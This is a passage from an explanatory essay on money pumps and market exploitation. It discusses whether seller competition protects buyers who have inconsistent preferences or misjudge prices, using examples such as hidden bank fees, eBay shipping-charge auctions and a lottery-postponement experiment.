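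Competition could still help that candidate, because rival deans would undercut the fee for each swap. It would also weaken the pumps in which an agent pays to prevent an offer, since paying one adversary is pointless if another will make the same offer. The agent with the sure million would then keep its $15,000, though it would still accept the swap after a low ball.

Competition doesn't prevent every bad result. Suppose Laibson's agent starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units for days 1, 2 and 3. Even if it foresees its own behaviour, competitive trading leaves it with 3, 2 and 1. Nobody has taken anything from it, since the total is still 6, but on each of the three days it would rather have kept its original plan. Closing the market would therefore make it better off. It trades on day 1 because it knows that it will trade on day 2 anyway.

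### When competition fails to protect

In the simplest case, competition fails to protect a buyer because there is only one seller. Laibson imagines someone who thinks eating an apple will save their life and would pay $10 million for one. This mistake costs them nothing, because shops sell apples to everyone at the same price. But if they think only one farm's apples will work, that farm's owner can charge them a fortune.

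In an earlier version of their paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) find that markets may also fail to prevent exploitation when trading is costly, though this is plausible only for agents who misjudge their own future behaviour.

Adding sellers lowers prices surprisingly little when buyers choose partly at random. Laibson describes sellers of identical goods whose customers misjudge each one's value by a random amount. If the errors follow a bell curve, going from ten sellers to a million cuts the mark-up by only about two-thirds. For the softmax rule, the mark-up with n sellers is T · n/(n − 1), where T is the temperature, so it never falls below T. The softmax agent with a temperature of 10 cents would overpay by 20 cents with two sellers and by about 10 cents with a million.

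Hidden charges cause a different problem, in which sellers make no profit and some buyers still lose. Suppose a bank account costs $100 a year to provide, and half the customers don't foresee $50 in extra fees. The other half avoid the fees, which takes effort they would pay $10 to skip. Competing banks then charge $75 for the account, since the fees bring in another $25 per customer on average. Customers who overlook the fees pay $125. No bank gains by warning them and offering an account without hidden fees for $100, because once they understood the fees, they would do better to keep the $75 account and avoid them, at a total cost of $85 including the effort.

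The buyers in Rubinstein and Spiegler's model judge a lottery by how it turned out for one earlier customer. They also lose in a market because they misjudge what they are buying.

### What sellers have taken

Laibson reports that Hossain and Morgan ran 80 auctions on eBay in 2003, varying how much of the price was a shipping charge. The average revenue was $7.54 with free shipping and $10.14 with a $3.99 shipping charge, including the charge. Bidders who paid attention to the total would have lowered their bids by $3.99, so the seller gained $2.60 from those who didn't.

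Brown, Hossain and Morgan followed this in 2010 with 76 auctions of iPods. Increasing the shipping charge by $1 raised revenue by $1.13 when the charge appeared only at checkout, and by 66 cents when it appeared at the top of the page. But for charges up to about $15, they estimated that showing the charge brought in more money than hiding it, perhaps because bidders distrust a seller who doesn't state it.

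Credit card companies seem to target people who are likely to make such mistakes. Ru and Schoar found in 2018 that card issuers sent less educated people offers with low introductory rates and high late fees.

These sellers took money from people who overlooked a charge, and someone whose preferences satisfy all four axioms could overlook one too. The fee for postponing a choice in Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment is closer to a money pump. The participants knew about the fee and learned nothing by waiting, so anyone who paid the 50p got a lottery they could have had for free. They postponed 486 of 23,100 choices, mostly between lotteries that were hard to compare, and the share of participants who postponed at least once in a round stayed at about 15%. Some may have been paying to avoid the effort of deciding. Since only one choice in 75 counted, the fees cost about a penny per participant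 on average.
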